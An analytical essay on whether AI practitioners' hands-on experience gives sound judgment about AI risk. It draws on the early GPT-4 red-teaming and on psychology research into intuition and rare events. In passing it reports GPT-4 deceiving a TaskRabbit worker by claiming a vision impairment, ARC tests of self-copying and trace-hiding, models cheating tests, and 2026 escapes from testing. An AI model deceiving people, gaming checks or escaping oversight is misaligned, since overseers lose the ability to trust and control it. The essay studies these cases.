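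They openly described what GPT-4 could not do. It retained nothing from one session to the next, made elementary arithmetic mistakes, played noughts and crosses terribly, and confidently gave the wrong gate for a McDonald's at Seattle's airport. Bubeck's favourite demonstration was a sum in which the model could change one digit to reach a given result. A person would try the digits in turn, but GPT-4 picked one more or less at random and then gave a justification for its wrong answer. He concluded that it could not plan ahead or discover anything new, such as a proof of an unproved theorem. GPT-4 therefore did not meet the paper's own definition of AGI, which is presumably why the title uses the word "sparks".

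All 14 researchers reached similar conclusions, though several had begun as sceptics. Lee had worried that Microsoft was putting too much money into this technology. The mathematician Ronen Eldan had thought such models were bluffing, and changed his mind only after long mathematical conversations with GPT-4. Such changes of mind are stronger evidence than the approval of people who were already enthusiastic. But the researchers' agreement is weaker evidence than 14 independent judgments would be, because they swapped their most striking examples every week and could talk to nobody else.

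### The objection that nobody could check

The researchers had worked with an early version that OpenAI never released. Khaleej Times' *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, a reprint from the New York Times, pointed out that outside experts therefore could not verify the paper's claims. Microsoft said the public version was less powerful. If an outsider repeated a test and got a worse answer, nobody could tell whether the researchers had exaggerated or OpenAI's later training had changed the model.

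Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University called the paper an example of companies using the research format for publicity, and noted that its introduction describes its own approach as subjective and informal. In Wired's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023), the computer scientist Talia Ringer said the paper had "some interesting phenomena" followed by "really over-the-top claims". Emily Bender called the paper a "fan fiction novella" on the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000.

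Sap thought the paper claimed too much, even though he, like Bubeck, had used GPT-4 before its release. He had been on the red team, where he tested how the model portrayed people of different genders, and he thought OpenAI had done "a pretty darn good job" of removing overt toxicity.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik objected to the interpretation. She said that everybody, including people who work on complicated machines, attributes human qualities to them. Bubeck's account somewhat supports this. He was disappointed that GPT-4 forgot their good times together, and he took its advice on an argument with his wife.

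### Specialists with narrower worries

Most red-teamers tested GPT-4 on one subject and formed a view about that subject. Roya Pakzad, who studies technology and human rights, found that the model invented more names, numbers and events in Farsi than in English. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi and the only African tester, got prejudiced answers about particular groups.

The weapons specialists got more alarming results. Andrew White, a professor of chemical engineering, connected GPT-4 to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers. The model suggested a compound that could serve as a chemical weapon and found somewhere to have it made. Other testers compared GPT-4 with search engines on weapons questions and found that it made research faster, sometimes by several hours, and no less accurate. But it often gave vague or wrong instructions, especially in long answers, and the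 testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances.

Lauren Kahn, who studies military uses of AI at the Council on Foreign Relations, spent about 10 hours looking for anything that made GPT-4 more dangerous than Google. "I didn't think it was that scary," she told Gaulkin (2023), in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do …*. She thought most of the danger came from malicious people who already existed. But she told Murgia that she had not expected such a "detailed how-to" when she asked about cyberattacks on military systems. The two remarks are compatible, because the model's ability surprised her but she did not think it would change what attackers could achieve.

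In Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, "red team" member says*, Aviv Ovadya, a researcher at Harvard, argued that GPT-4 would affect public institutions and trust, and that society lacked the resilience to absorb these effects. He was worried about them because a red team could not find them by attacking the model. He proposed "violet teaming", in which people would use the technology before its release to build defences for those institutions, such as tools for detecting fraud and manipulation.

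José Hernández-Orallo and Dan Hendrycks, both AI researchers, looked beyond the version they had used. Hernández-Orallo stressed that GPT-4 was frozen and had no memory, and asked what would happen once somebody connected it to the internet. Hendrycks feared a world in which chatbots could access people's bank accounts and humans were "out of the loop".

### Abilities: what the record confirms

OpenAI published exam results with the release, which allow a first check on what the early users had said about the model's abilities.

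| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| US bar exam (simulated) | about 10th percentile | about 90th percentile |
| US biology olympiad, semifinal | 31st–33rd percentile | 99th–100th percentile |
| Medical knowledge self-assessment | 53% | 75% |
| GRE writing (for graduate school entry) | about 54th percentile | about 54th percentile |
| AP English Literature (for school leavers) | 2 out of 5 | 2 out of 5 |
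| Codeforces (competitive programming) | below 5th percentile | below 5th percentile |
| Leetcode, hard programming problems | 0 of 45 | 3 of 45 |

Labenz's judgment held up well. He had said the model was close to experts on established professional knowledge, and the largest gains were in that area. Doing well on an exam is different from doing well in a consultation, but he could later cite a Harvard evaluation in which a version of GPT-4 that could read images beat human respondents on 934 difficult medical cases. In the same evaluation, it missed some obvious diagnoses.

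Bubeck overstated GPT-4's coding ability. In the Microsoft interview he called it "absolutely superhuman at coding", and said it had beaten every human user of a site that offers mock Amazon job interviews. The interview score may well be accurate, but such questions test only a narrow range of coding skills. GPT-4 solved 67% of the short Python problems in one standard benchmark, which made it a useful assistant, but most competitive programmers were better at hard problems. He also said that "in my novice eyes" it wrote as well as some of the best authors, but under the examiners' mark schemes its writing scored no higher than GPT-3.5's.

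The early users were right that GPT-4 was a big step, and right about much of the routine work they could check. They went wrong when they generalized from a striking result to a whole field. Bubeck had warned against this, saying that tests designed for people rest on hidden assumptions about the test-taker.

He did better on future abilities. He thought it plausible, though not certain, that such systems would come to prove new theorems, and he asked what it would mean if GPT-5 proved the Riemann hypothesis. The unreleased version of Claude proved it in November 2026. He also suspected that a model would need a somewhat different way of generating text to plan and correct itself, and developers have since trained models to reason at length before they answer. A longtime AI researcher told This American Life that next-word prediction would soon reach its limit, perhaps not much above GPT-4.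 This was wrong as a forecast about AI, but it is harder to judge as a claim about next-word prediction alone, because later models also had other kinds of training.

Labenz's economic forecasts have only partly come true. He expected the model to sell, and by his own second-hand estimate OpenAI's revenue rose from about $2 million a month in 2022 to perhaps $125 million a month by the end of 2023. He also expected it to take business from professionals "extremely quickly". If it did, there was still no mass unemployment in the US figures Ng cited in May 2026.

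### Dangers: what appeared and what did not

Labenz's judgment that GPT-4 was too weak to cause a catastrophe has held up. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that tested several early versions, had stronger evidence for the same view. It gave the model a program that could run code, a little money and tasks such as copying an AI system to a new server and hiding its traces. GPT-4 was ineffective at spreading and sustaining itself. This result was preliminary, because ARC did not have the final version and could not give the model extra training for the task.

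In one of ARC's tests, which became famous, GPT-4 hired a worker through the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. When prompted to reason aloud, the model wrote that it should make up an excuse, and it told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The model was far too weak for this to matter much, but evaluators now regularly test stronger models for deception in pursuit of a task.

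Labenz was partly wrong about OpenAI's intentions, and he said so. In the autumn of 2022 he had concluded that the company's safety work showed little promise. Then ChatGPT came out, and he ran his old red-team prompts on it the same day. People soon found many ways around its safeguards, but doing so took some ingenuity, and he emailed OpenAI to call this a "major positive update". He later described what he had seen as a slice in time. He could check the unfinished model's dental advice immediately but had no such way to check OpenAI's plans, so his two months with the model taught him a great deal about it and very little about those plans.

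His fear about the next generation is the hardest to judge. He had warned that it might be too dangerous to release without advances in safety. OpenAI did improve its methods, so the situation he warned about did not arise, and many people found GPT-5 disappointing when it arrived. The escapes from testing in the summer of 2026 look more like what he feared. If those are the right comparison, he was right about the direction but expected it several years too soon.

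Hernández-Orallo and Hendrycks correctly said that the danger would change if agents had tools and a route to other people's computers. The agents involved in the 2026 incidents had both.

White's warning about chemistry has been neither confirmed nor refuted. If nobody makes a weapon with a chatbot's help, the safeguards may have worked, few people may have wanted to try, or the difficult part may be something a chatbot doesn't help with. Yong-Bee Lim of the Council on Strategic Risks favoured the last explanation, because GPT-4 did not seem to supply the steps that come after acquiring the materials. Ovadya's concern about public trust is even harder to settle, because in the Marketplace interview he gave no measure of trust and no date.

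### What early access added to test scores

OpenAI could have warned the world that a large improvement was coming without giving anyone outside the company access. While GPT-4 was still in training, OpenAI staff extrapolated from much smaller models and accurately predicted how well it would guess the next word in a text. They also predicted its pass rate on most of a set of coding problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. These forecasts did not depend on anyone's impressions of the model, but they were little help in predicting which everyday tasks it would suddenly be able to do.

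Early users had an advantage partly because they had access to GPT-4. During Labenz's two months of testing, researchers at least twice published findings that AI still could not do some task. He tried a few of their questions on GPT-4, and it performed at human level. The published tests were sound, and the researchers could have learned the same thing by running them on GPT-4. OpenAI had told the testers in his programme not to run benchmarks, but he got round the rule by entering the questions by hand.

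Other discoveries required a person to explore the model. No standard benchmark of the time would have asked a model to restore a horn to a unicorn, or led it over several turns from worry about AI to a list of people to kill. Benchmarks also use fixed wording, and results could depend heavily on wording, as the case of the tester who saw no improvement over GPT-3 shows. The early users also used the model before OpenAI had trained it to refuse harmful requests. Labenz thinks this is the experience the public most lacks, because people who have used only the finished product may assume that good behaviour comes with intelligence.

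The same freedom let people stop exploring when something amazed them. Labenz wrote that early, exclusive access is "thrilling", and that he could understand people chasing the feeling "past the point of prudence". People exploring a model freely also rarely count its failures. OpenAI said that it hand-picked the examples of harmful output in its system card, so they show what the model could be made to do, but not how often it would do it.

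OpenAI later combined the two methods. For GPT-4o, in 2024, it used more than 100 outside red-teamers who together spoke 45 languages, and the *GPT-4o System Card* describes turning the risks they found into structured measurements. With GPT-4, this step had sometimes failed. Labenz had submitted a prompt that openly told the model to act as a criminal and trick someone into revealing personal information. He retried it on each new version and reported the results. The model kept complying until November 2023, when a new version refused the original wording but still complied when he worded the request less bluntly.

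## When working experience produces sound judgment

Practitioners who dismiss AI catastrophe and those who fear it disagree about four questions: whether the work teaches anything about long-run risk, whether memory distorts the lesson, whether working closely with AI shapes people's views or people with certain views end up doing that work, and whether practitioners' past impressions proved correct. The first question comes before the others because, if debugging carried no information about catastrophe, even an engineer with a perfect memory would learn nothing about it from the work.

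### Valid cues and quick feedback

Psychologists largely agree on when experience makes a person's hunches trustworthy. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) is the best-known statement of those conditions. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, and Gary Klein had spent his studying professionals whose intuition was superb. They expected to disagree, but after several years of comparing their views, they found that they agreed on most of the substance.

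Kahneman's doubts went back to the 1950s, when he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. After each assessment, he was convinced he could tell how the candidate would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his predictions were almost useless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

Klein studied the commanders of firefighting crews, who usually thought of a single plan, ran through it in their heads and used it if it seemed to work. Other researchers in his tradition studied nurses who cared for newborn babies and could spot a life-threatening infection before blood tests detected it. The nurses had real tacit knowledge, which they couldn't explain at first. When the researchers questioned them closely about particular babies, they found a set of signs. Some were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection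 in adults.

Kahneman and Klein attribute the difference to two conditions. The environment must provide valid cues, meaning things a person could notice that have a stable relationship to what happens next. The person also needs long practice with quick, clear feedback. A baby who is falling ill shows signs of it, and the nurse soon learns whether her suspicion was correct. Share prices fail the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a rise, the price would already have risen. Valid cues do not have to give certainty. Poker players get better at recognising good bets even though they lose many of them.

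Both conditions hold for weather forecasters. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) reports that when meteorologists gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. In most other kinds of prediction, people who are 90% confident are right about 70% of the time.

### Skill in one part of a job

A person can meet these conditions in one part of a job and not in another. The result is skill at some of a profession's tasks and little or none at others, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. They think most professionals have it. Auditors who are good with hard figures such as unpaid invoices may be much worse at noticing fraud. A financial analyst may judge a company's commercial prospects well and have no skill at telling whether its shares are underpriced. Both tasks draw on the same knowledge of the company, so the analyst can easily move from one to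 the other without noticing.

According to Kahneman and Klein, a correct intuition and a mistaken one feel the same, so an analyst can't use confidence to tell them apart. How sure people feel depends largely on how consistent their evidence is, so repetitive, weak evidence tends to make them overconfident. An engineer who has seen the same kind of silly failure 200 times has very consistent evidence. It is excellent evidence about that failure, but the last 190 cases add almost nothing about whether AI will be dangerous in twenty years. The same is true for a user who has seen 200 impressive successes.

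In Klein's experience, engineers and weather forecasters typically resist giving opinions outside their own area, which is a partial defence of engineers' judgment. A structural engineer, for example, will say that someone else knows more about a particular material. Klein and Kahneman link this modesty to work with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error. Engineers have all three when debugging but none when forecasting extinction, so their modesty may not carry over. Andrew Ng showed this modesty in 2015 when he said he didn't know how to work productively on the problem, but not when he called the danger "a phantom".

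### Kind and wicked environments

Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. In the early twentieth century, a New York doctor became famous for diagnosing typhoid before its symptoms appeared. He felt patients' tongues to make the diagnosis and carried the disease from one patient to the next on his hands, so his predictions always came true.

The psychologist Robin Hogarth used the story to introduce what he called wicked learning environments, where feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In a kind environment, feedback is plentiful and accurate. In *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) refine the distinction by comparing the setting where a person learns with the setting where they apply the lesson. The environment is kind if the two match, apart from random noise, and wicked if they differ systematically, in which case more experience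 may not help.

Several of their examples have close counterparts in AI work. Managers notice when an employee falls short but seldom find out how much more the employee could have done. Likewise, an engineer who sees an agent fail at the sixth step and stops it after the tenth never finds out what it could have done with two hundred. Managers also abandon a new process after a bad start, so they never collect the evidence that might change their minds. A programmer who gives up on coding agents after one bad month makes the same mistake.

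People who work closely with an AI system can give it too much credit for good results. Hogarth and colleagues imagine a personnel manager who trusts a selection test because the people it picks do well, although they do well partly because the company gives them excellent mentors. Anthropic's staff did something similar when they credited Mythos Preview with research contributions, although a human had sometimes specified the approach.

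### What practitioners get feedback on

Of the four judgments a practitioner might make about AI, the judgment about present behaviour comes closest to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions. A build passes or fails within minutes, and the engineer sees hundreds of builds. Engineers who do this work for months should develop a sound sense of when a model is about to go wrong on it.

Even choices that seem to be matters of taste, such as which experiment to run, can get quick feedback. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well people and AI models choose experiments on eight open-ended AI research problems, where each result could inform the next experiment. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each problem, from a pool of 24 experts. The test did not compare experts with beginners, so it doesn't show how much of the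 experts' skill came from experience.

Feedback can mislead practitioners even about present behaviour. When a model passes the tests by cheating, the engineer sees a pass and learns to trust the model a little more. Practitioners therefore judge present behaviour better when failures are obvious than when the model is pursuing the wrong goal.

Judging the next year or two is harder because practitioners must wait that long to learn whether they were right. In ten years, someone can make and check only five consecutive two-year forecasts, while a weather forecaster can make and check more than that in a week. The systems also change before a forecast can be checked. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) describes a research task that Hall gave an AI in January 2026. Hall took it as a sign of upheaval in the social sciences, but by November it felt "almost trivial".

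Practitioners could still do well if they learned the pace of change. Hogarth and colleagues point out that a changing environment can be kind for learning when the change follows a pattern, as the seasons do. But the pattern in AI is hard to read even from careful measurements. The research skill in Sherburn's test, measured by efficiency with computing power, doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months after that. The models' final scores on the same tasks showed no such break. When measurements disagree like this, an engineer is unlikely to be able to tell from memory whether progress has sped up. Short-range forecasting can work, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found the median forecast close on most of its benchmarks, but people can extrapolate a published trend without using the models themselves.

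People who predict when human-level AI will arrive have had no feedback except from predicted dates that have already passed. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, compared this task with a list of features that psychologists associate with good expert judgment, such as repetition, feedback and predictable problems. They found that the task clearly had only one of the listed features, which was that people expect such predictions to contain errors.

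Armstrong and Sotala (2012) also reported, mistakenly, that 95 published predictions looked much the same whether they came from experts or from other people. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traced the mistake to a misread spreadsheet column, which recorded how each person had reached a prediction, not whether the person was an expert. Some people, including Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction. It removes one piece of evidence against the experts but adds none in their favour, and it doesn't affect the argument from missing feedback.

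Experience is an even worse guide to catastrophe, because any feedback would come too late. Larrick and Feiler describe how people learned which mushrooms are poisonous when somebody ate one and the onlookers remembered. Societies can learn this way about dangers that no individual could safely explore alone. But human extinction would leave no onlookers, and people who had permanently lost control of AI could not use the lesson. Before a catastrophe, a practitioner's working days would look ordinary whether or not one was coming.

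Experience with smaller accidents can partly make up for a lack of experience with catastrophes. Many people observed the escapes of models from testing in the summer of 2026. But learning about catastrophe from those escapes requires a theory of how small incidents relate to large ones, and people disagree about that theory.

When researchers have no outcomes to check judgments against, they sometimes measure agreement with experts instead. Anthropic built a test of research judgment from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments. A model's score depends on how often it prefers the same proposal as experienced safety researchers. The company estimates that human researchers agree with the test's answers 77% of the time. The test is a sensible way to measure whether a model shares the researchers' taste, but it can't show whether the proposals they prefer would make AI safer.

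### How much one report should change an outsider's mind

Weak evidence still counts for something, and a likelihood ratio expresses how much. It compares how probable a report would be if a claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false. The rule for using it is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, which is odds of 1 to 9. The table shows how likely this person should think a catastrophe is after hearing from one practitioner. All the figures are invented for illustration.

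| Report | Probability if catastrophe is coming | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | The 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A debugger dismisses the danger | 80% | 90% | 0.89 | about 9% |
| A debugger does not dismiss it | 20% | 10% | 2 | about 18% |
| A close user is alarmed | 60% | 20% | 3 | 25% |
| A close user is not alarmed | 40% | 80% | 0.5 | about 5% |

A debugger's dismissal of the risk is weak evidence, however expert the debugger is, because on these figures most debuggers would dismiss it in either case. A debugger who is worried despite spending all day with broken software should change a listener's view much more than one who isn't worried. Close users' reports carry more weight, whether they are worried or dismissive, only because of the table's assumption that their reactions depend more on the facts.

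The real dispute is over that assumption, since anyone can check the multiplication. Measuring the ratios would require observing practitioners in many worlds where AI turned out catastrophic and many where it did not, so people have to argue for them from what they know about how practitioners form their views.

A sceptic such as Ng could say that engineers would be the first to notice a dangerous system emerging, so perhaps only 30% of debuggers would still be dismissive if one were coming. One dismissal would then cut the 10% probability of catastrophe to less than 4%. The sceptic could also say that people who join a company founded on worry about AI are inclined to be alarmed whatever they see, so perhaps 60% would be alarmed if catastrophe were coming and 55% if it weren't. Their alarm would then raise the 10% only to about 11%. Yudkowsky's argument about felt difficulty supports giving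 the debuggers' dismissals little weight. If frontier work feels equally hard every year, debuggers are almost as likely to feel that AI is far off when it is near as when it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Kahneman and Klein's conditions help decide between such claims. If practitioners have had valid cues and good feedback, their judgments should depend on the facts, which moves the ratio away from 1. If they have had neither, the ratio should be close to 1 unless some other argument connects what they see with the danger.

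### Why many reports may count as few

Multiplying the ratios for every practitioner who speaks up gives results that nobody should accept, because it assumes that each person reached a view independently. With the figures in the table, three alarmed users would raise the 10% to 75%, and ten would raise it above 99.9%. Ten dismissive debuggers would lower it to about 3%.

Colleagues watch the same demonstrations, talk to one another, and may have chosen their employer for similar reasons, so the likelihood ratio for a second report has to take the first as given. Suppose a colleague of an alarmed user would also be alarmed 90% of the time if catastrophe is coming and 85% of the time if it is not. The second alarm would then raise the estimated risk from 25% to only about 26%. The 1,324 signatures on the July statement are much better evidence of what AI company staff want than one signature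 would be, but they amount to far fewer than 1,324 separate pieces of evidence about whether AI will kill anyone.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) describes an extreme case, in which 241 language models from 33 developers were asked a survey question about the risk. The paper warns that the answers "are not independent judgments" and probably echo the models' training data, including published polls of experts. Much of the apparent agreement could therefore come from the same few surveys. People also repeat what they have read, so agreement among them should be discounted too, though by less.

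Reports add more information when they come from people who had different evidence, or who had expected the opposite of what they found, as the sceptics on Microsoft's GPT-4 team had.

### Knowing how quickly faults give way

Defenders of hands-on experience can accept all this and still argue that the conditions leave out what practitioners know best. An outsider can see that a new model no longer makes a certain mistake, but the people who fixed it also know how long the fix took, how many ideas they tried, and whether it removed other faults that nobody had been working on. Over many fixes, they may develop a sense of how quickly problems can be solved. Published test scores do not record this, and practitioners may be no better able to put it into words than the nurses were.

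The best argument for trusting practitioners' judgment is that they see how faults respond when someone works on them. This experience is persuasive partly because it meets the conditions for sound judgment: the fault's response is a cue they can learn from, and feedback often comes within days. It also gives them a sense of the rate of change, which forecasting needs. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives some reason to think such a sense could be useful over longer periods. It notes that single breakthroughs are unpredictable, but that progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been impressively regular over the long run. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a large survey of researchers, acknowledges that they have no known talent for forecasting, but still ranks them among the people best placed to guess because they know the technology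 and have experience of how it progresses.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested a related kind of judgment. They showed 25 researchers descriptions of pairs of competing ideas and asked which idea in each pair had worked better on a set of benchmarks. The researchers worked in the relevant field, and most had published on the topic they were judging. Five of them judged each pair, and their majority vote was right on 48.9% of the 45 pairs, no better than chance. Counting only the best researcher on each topic raised this to 60%, but selecting the top scorers afterwards would also raise the accuracy of a group that was guessing.

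A language model trained on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier comparisons was right on 64.4% of the same pairs and 77% of a larger set of 1,585. So the descriptions did contain valid cues, and the researchers had not learned them. They may never have had the chance, since few people see the results of thousands of comparisons. Wen and colleagues' results are still consistent with the defenders' view, however. With only 45 pairs, the test could have missed a modest skill. The researchers also spent only about nine minutes judging each pair from written summaries, which is very different from spending weeks trying to make an idea work.

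A practitioner's sense of which faults can be fixed has limits. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", progress that comes from sustained work and money, from insight, which needs a new idea. People predict insight badly and grind fairly well, although those directly involved in a project are worse at predicting grind than their managers. An engineer who has seen a hundred faults fixed has learned about grind, and may be wrong to expect the next fault to be fixed too if it needs a new idea. Yann LeCun's claim about world models is in effect that some faults can't be fixed by more of the same work.

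The faults that matter most for catastrophic risk are those in which an AI pursues the wrong goals. Samuel Marks says developers can "nudge" AIs towards better behaviour but cannot make it dependable. His remark deserves more weight than his colleagues' percentages because it describes how these faults respond to attempts to fix them, which he works on directly. But the feedback on such fixes can be misleading, since a model that had only learned to recognise the tests would also appear fixed.

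Practitioners could test their judgment by writing down, before they start on a fault, how long they expect the fix to take and what else they expect it to change. A few months of such notes would give them the quick, clear feedback that weather forecasters get. Interviewers could also ask about particular cases, as the researchers who studied nurses did. An engineer can answer "Which faults did you expect to fix this year and couldn't?" from experience, and an outsider would learn more from that answer than from the engineer's opinion about extinction.

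## How memorable failures and recent successes can mislead

A mistaken hunch feels the same as a sound one, so it helps to know where mistaken hunches come from. Psychologists have found several sources, which together could lead people who debug AI systems to dismiss long-run risk and people who use them closely to be alarmed by it, even if their work had taught them nothing about that risk.

### The examples people remember

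In one experiment in *Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973), participants heard a list of names and judged whether it contained more men or more women. Some lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. Of 99 participants, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. People who tried to recall the names also remembered more of the famous ones. *The effect of increasing the memorability of category instances* (Lewandowsky and Smith, 1983) explained that this implies that making examples of a category more memorable should also make the category seem larger.

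K, L, N, R and V appear more often as the third letter of an English word than as the first, but most participants in the best-known experiment thought the opposite, presumably because it is easier to think of words by their first letter. FORRT's *Availability*, an online record of attempts to repeat the study, lists a successful replication from 2016 with about 2,900 participants and a medium-sized effect. Psychologists still disagree about the cause. One alternative explanation is that people pull all their estimates towards the average, overestimating small frequencies and underestimating large ones.

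A related finding, from ease-of-retrieval experiments, has weaker support. People who had to list many examples of something, which is hard, rated it as less common than people who listed only a few, apparently because of the effort. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, could fully explain 200 significant findings of this kind. The only replication with a plan registered in advance fits that conclusion. It is therefore safer to say that people judge from the examples they remember than from how easy remembering feels.

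Debuggers remember failures because their job is to fix them, and bad failures also mean late nights and apologies to customers. If they judge how common failures are by how easily they recall them, they could overestimate how often AI fails and so underestimate what it can do. To dismiss catastrophe on that basis, they would also have to assume that a system which often fails can't be dangerous. Memorable failures could also distort their view of which kinds are common. Read the Sequences' *Availability* describes a 1978 study in which people thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, although disease killed about sixteen times as many. Similarly, debuggers may remember an agent that deleted a customer's data but underestimate how often agents game their tests, because that can go unnoticed.

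### What fifty uses can miss

People overestimate how common memorable events are, but they can underestimate the likelihood of rare ones, because most people never experience them. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students in Haifa choices between gambles for small sums. Half read the odds. The others could press two unlabelled buttons as often as they liked to see what each paid, before choosing one to play for money.

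One choice was between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2 points. Of the students who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who had pressed the buttons. Across six such problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points. The students who read the odds acted as if rare events were more likely than they were, while those who pressed the buttons acted as if rare events were less likely.

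Much of the difference came from luck and small samples. The typical student pressed the buttons only 15 times per problem. In the example above, 12 of the 25 students who pressed buttons saw the big loss less often than expected, and all 12 chose the gamble. Of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected, only six chose the gamble.

The same arithmetic applies to someone trying out an AI system. If an event has probability p on each use, and the uses are independent, then

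probability of never seeing it in n uses = (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 1% event and 50 uses, this is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%.

| Chance of the event per use | Never seen in 50 uses | Never seen in 500 uses | Never seen in 5,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 60% | 0.7% | practically 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |

Suppose that 20 engineers each use an agent 50 times, and that the agent does something destructive in 1% of uses. About 12 of them will never see this happen. The other eight will see it at least once, so they will each observe a rate of 2% or more. None of the 20 can find the true rate from personal experience alone, but they could come close by pooling their logs.

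Fifty uses without a fault are still evidence against common faults. A fault with a 10% chance of appearing in each use would have only about a 1 in 200 chance of not appearing in 50 uses. But this calculation assumes that the risk is the same in every use, which would be wrong for cheating if models cheat mainly on hard tasks, as Gui's results suggest.

Later research confirmed the gap between reading and experience but found it to be smaller. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) put the average gap at 18.7 percentage points when people chose between a risky option and a safe one, and 7 points when both options were risky. The 2018 review found that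 small samples were the largest cause, but some of the gap remained when people had seen almost exactly the true frequencies, contrary to critics who had attributed the whole effect to sampling error. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) had also argued for an effect beyond sampling error. An engineer with a good memory may therefore still discount a rare failure because they have too few observations.

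People also tend to give more weight to the results they saw most recently. When Hertwig and colleagues tried to predict each student's choice from half of the results the student had seen, the first half predicted 59% of choices and the second half 75%. In the larger analysis, this recency effect appeared only when people could decide when to stop looking, which suggests that they often stop just after a run of results that convinces them. Practitioners can also decide when to stop, and someone who tries a new model until it does something astonishing, then tells colleagues about it, has ended the trial at its most favourable point.

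### Slow hazards and sudden shocks

Elke Weber, one of the researchers on the 2004 experiment, used these ideas in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006) to explain why the public worried so little about global warming, a danger that builds slowly. She argued that people take precautions when they feel worried, and that personal experience worries them more than statistics do. Serious effects of warming were still rare in most places, and even farmers and fishermen, whose living depends on the weather, might not get enough feedback from one year to the next to become alarmed.

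Someone who debugs AI systems is like the farmer, in that both work every day with something that may be changing and can miss the change that matters. But the comparison can't show that the AI danger is real. Climate scientists had measurements and models to establish that warming was a hazard, whatever farmers felt about it, while people still dispute whether the AI hazard exists. Weber's argument shows only that practitioners can be calm even when there is a serious, slow danger.

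Experience can also lead to better conclusions than reading. Weber describes how some parents refuse a childhood vaccine after reading that it causes high fever in up to 1 child in 1,000 and seizures in about 1 in 14,000. Doctors know the same figures but also remember thousands of children who had no trouble, so they strongly recommend the vaccine. Someone who knows about AI catastrophe only from articles may, like these parents, give a vividly described possibility more weight than its odds deserve. But nobody has a comparable figure for AI catastrophe, so nobody can say how far wrong the reader or the engineer is.

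Weber's account also implies that the same person can worry too little about an unlikely event most of the time and too much just after it happens. Hertwig and Wulff give an example from South Korea, where a visitor in a Seoul hotel learned that North Korea had just fired a missile, waited for sirens, and found the other guests calmly eating breakfast. North Korea carried out 147 missile tests between 1984 and March 2020. Yet South Koreans reacted to COVID-19 faster and more forcefully than most countries did, probably because a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, had caused panic there.

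An AI engineer could behave the same way. In the week after an agent shuts down everyone's jobs on a shared server, the engineer may overestimate the chance of a repeat while giving no weight to a loss of control that has never occurred. If months pass without a repeat, the worry about another shutdown may fade. Studies of near misses in engineering have found that they can reassure people as much as warn them.

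### Mistakes that count against a machine

People may also judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to play an admissions officer and predict how well real business students had done on their course. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. Participants then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus. Before choosing, each participant saw how the model had done on 15 students, how they had done themselves, both, or neither.

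The researchers ran five studies with between 206 and 1,036 participants each, including two in which people predicted how many airline passengers each US state had. The model was more accurate than people in every study. People's forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's in the studies about students, and nearly twice as much in those about passengers. Of the participants who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. Yet participants who saw both sets were less likely to bet on the model than those who had never seen it perform. When the researchers counted only those who had seen the model do better, the drop was statistically significant in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison. Because some earlier, similar studies had found weaker results, the researchers repeated one experiment with the largest sample of the five to check that the result was not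 due to chance.

In all four studies that tested this, seeing the model make fairly small errors lowered people's confidence in it. Their confidence in the human fell significantly in only one of the four, even though they saw the human make larger errors.

People who debug an AI system see its errors all day, so they may come to think less of it than its record warrants. It is less clear whether this makes them dismiss the risk of catastrophe. The participants chose whose forecasts to bet on, and nobody asked them whether the model was dangerous. People who fear unreliable AI in benefit offices and hospitals have also lost confidence in it, and that makes them worry more.

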